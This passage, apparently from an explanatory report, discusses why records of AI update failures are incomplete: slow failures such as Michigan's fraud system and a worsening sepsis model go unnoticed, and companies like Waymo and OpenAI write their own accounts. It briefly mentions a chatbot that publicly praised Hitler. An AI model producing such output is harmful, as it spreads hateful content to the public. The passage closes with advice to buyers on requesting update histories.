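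The record also leaves out failures that nobody noticed. A chatbot that praises Hitler in public attracts attention within hours, whereas Michigan's fraud system made false accusations for 22 months. If an update made a sepsis model slightly worse at one hospital, a few more patients would become seriously ill, and doctors might attribute this to the disease rather than the model. News reports probably cover a larger share of sudden, public failures than of slow ones.

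The companies also wrote most of these accounts themselves. Waymo had a legal duty to describe its defects to the regulator, and OpenAI was unusually frank about overruling its testers, but both could still choose what to explain. For example, Waymo reported that its own monitoring had found the first school bus incident, but outsiders could not easily check whether the company had recognised the problem at the time.

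A buyer can get better figures by asking a supplier to list every update from the past two years, including those that caused no problems. The list should give the reason for each update, the tests it passed, whether the supplier later withdrew it, and how long any problem lasted.
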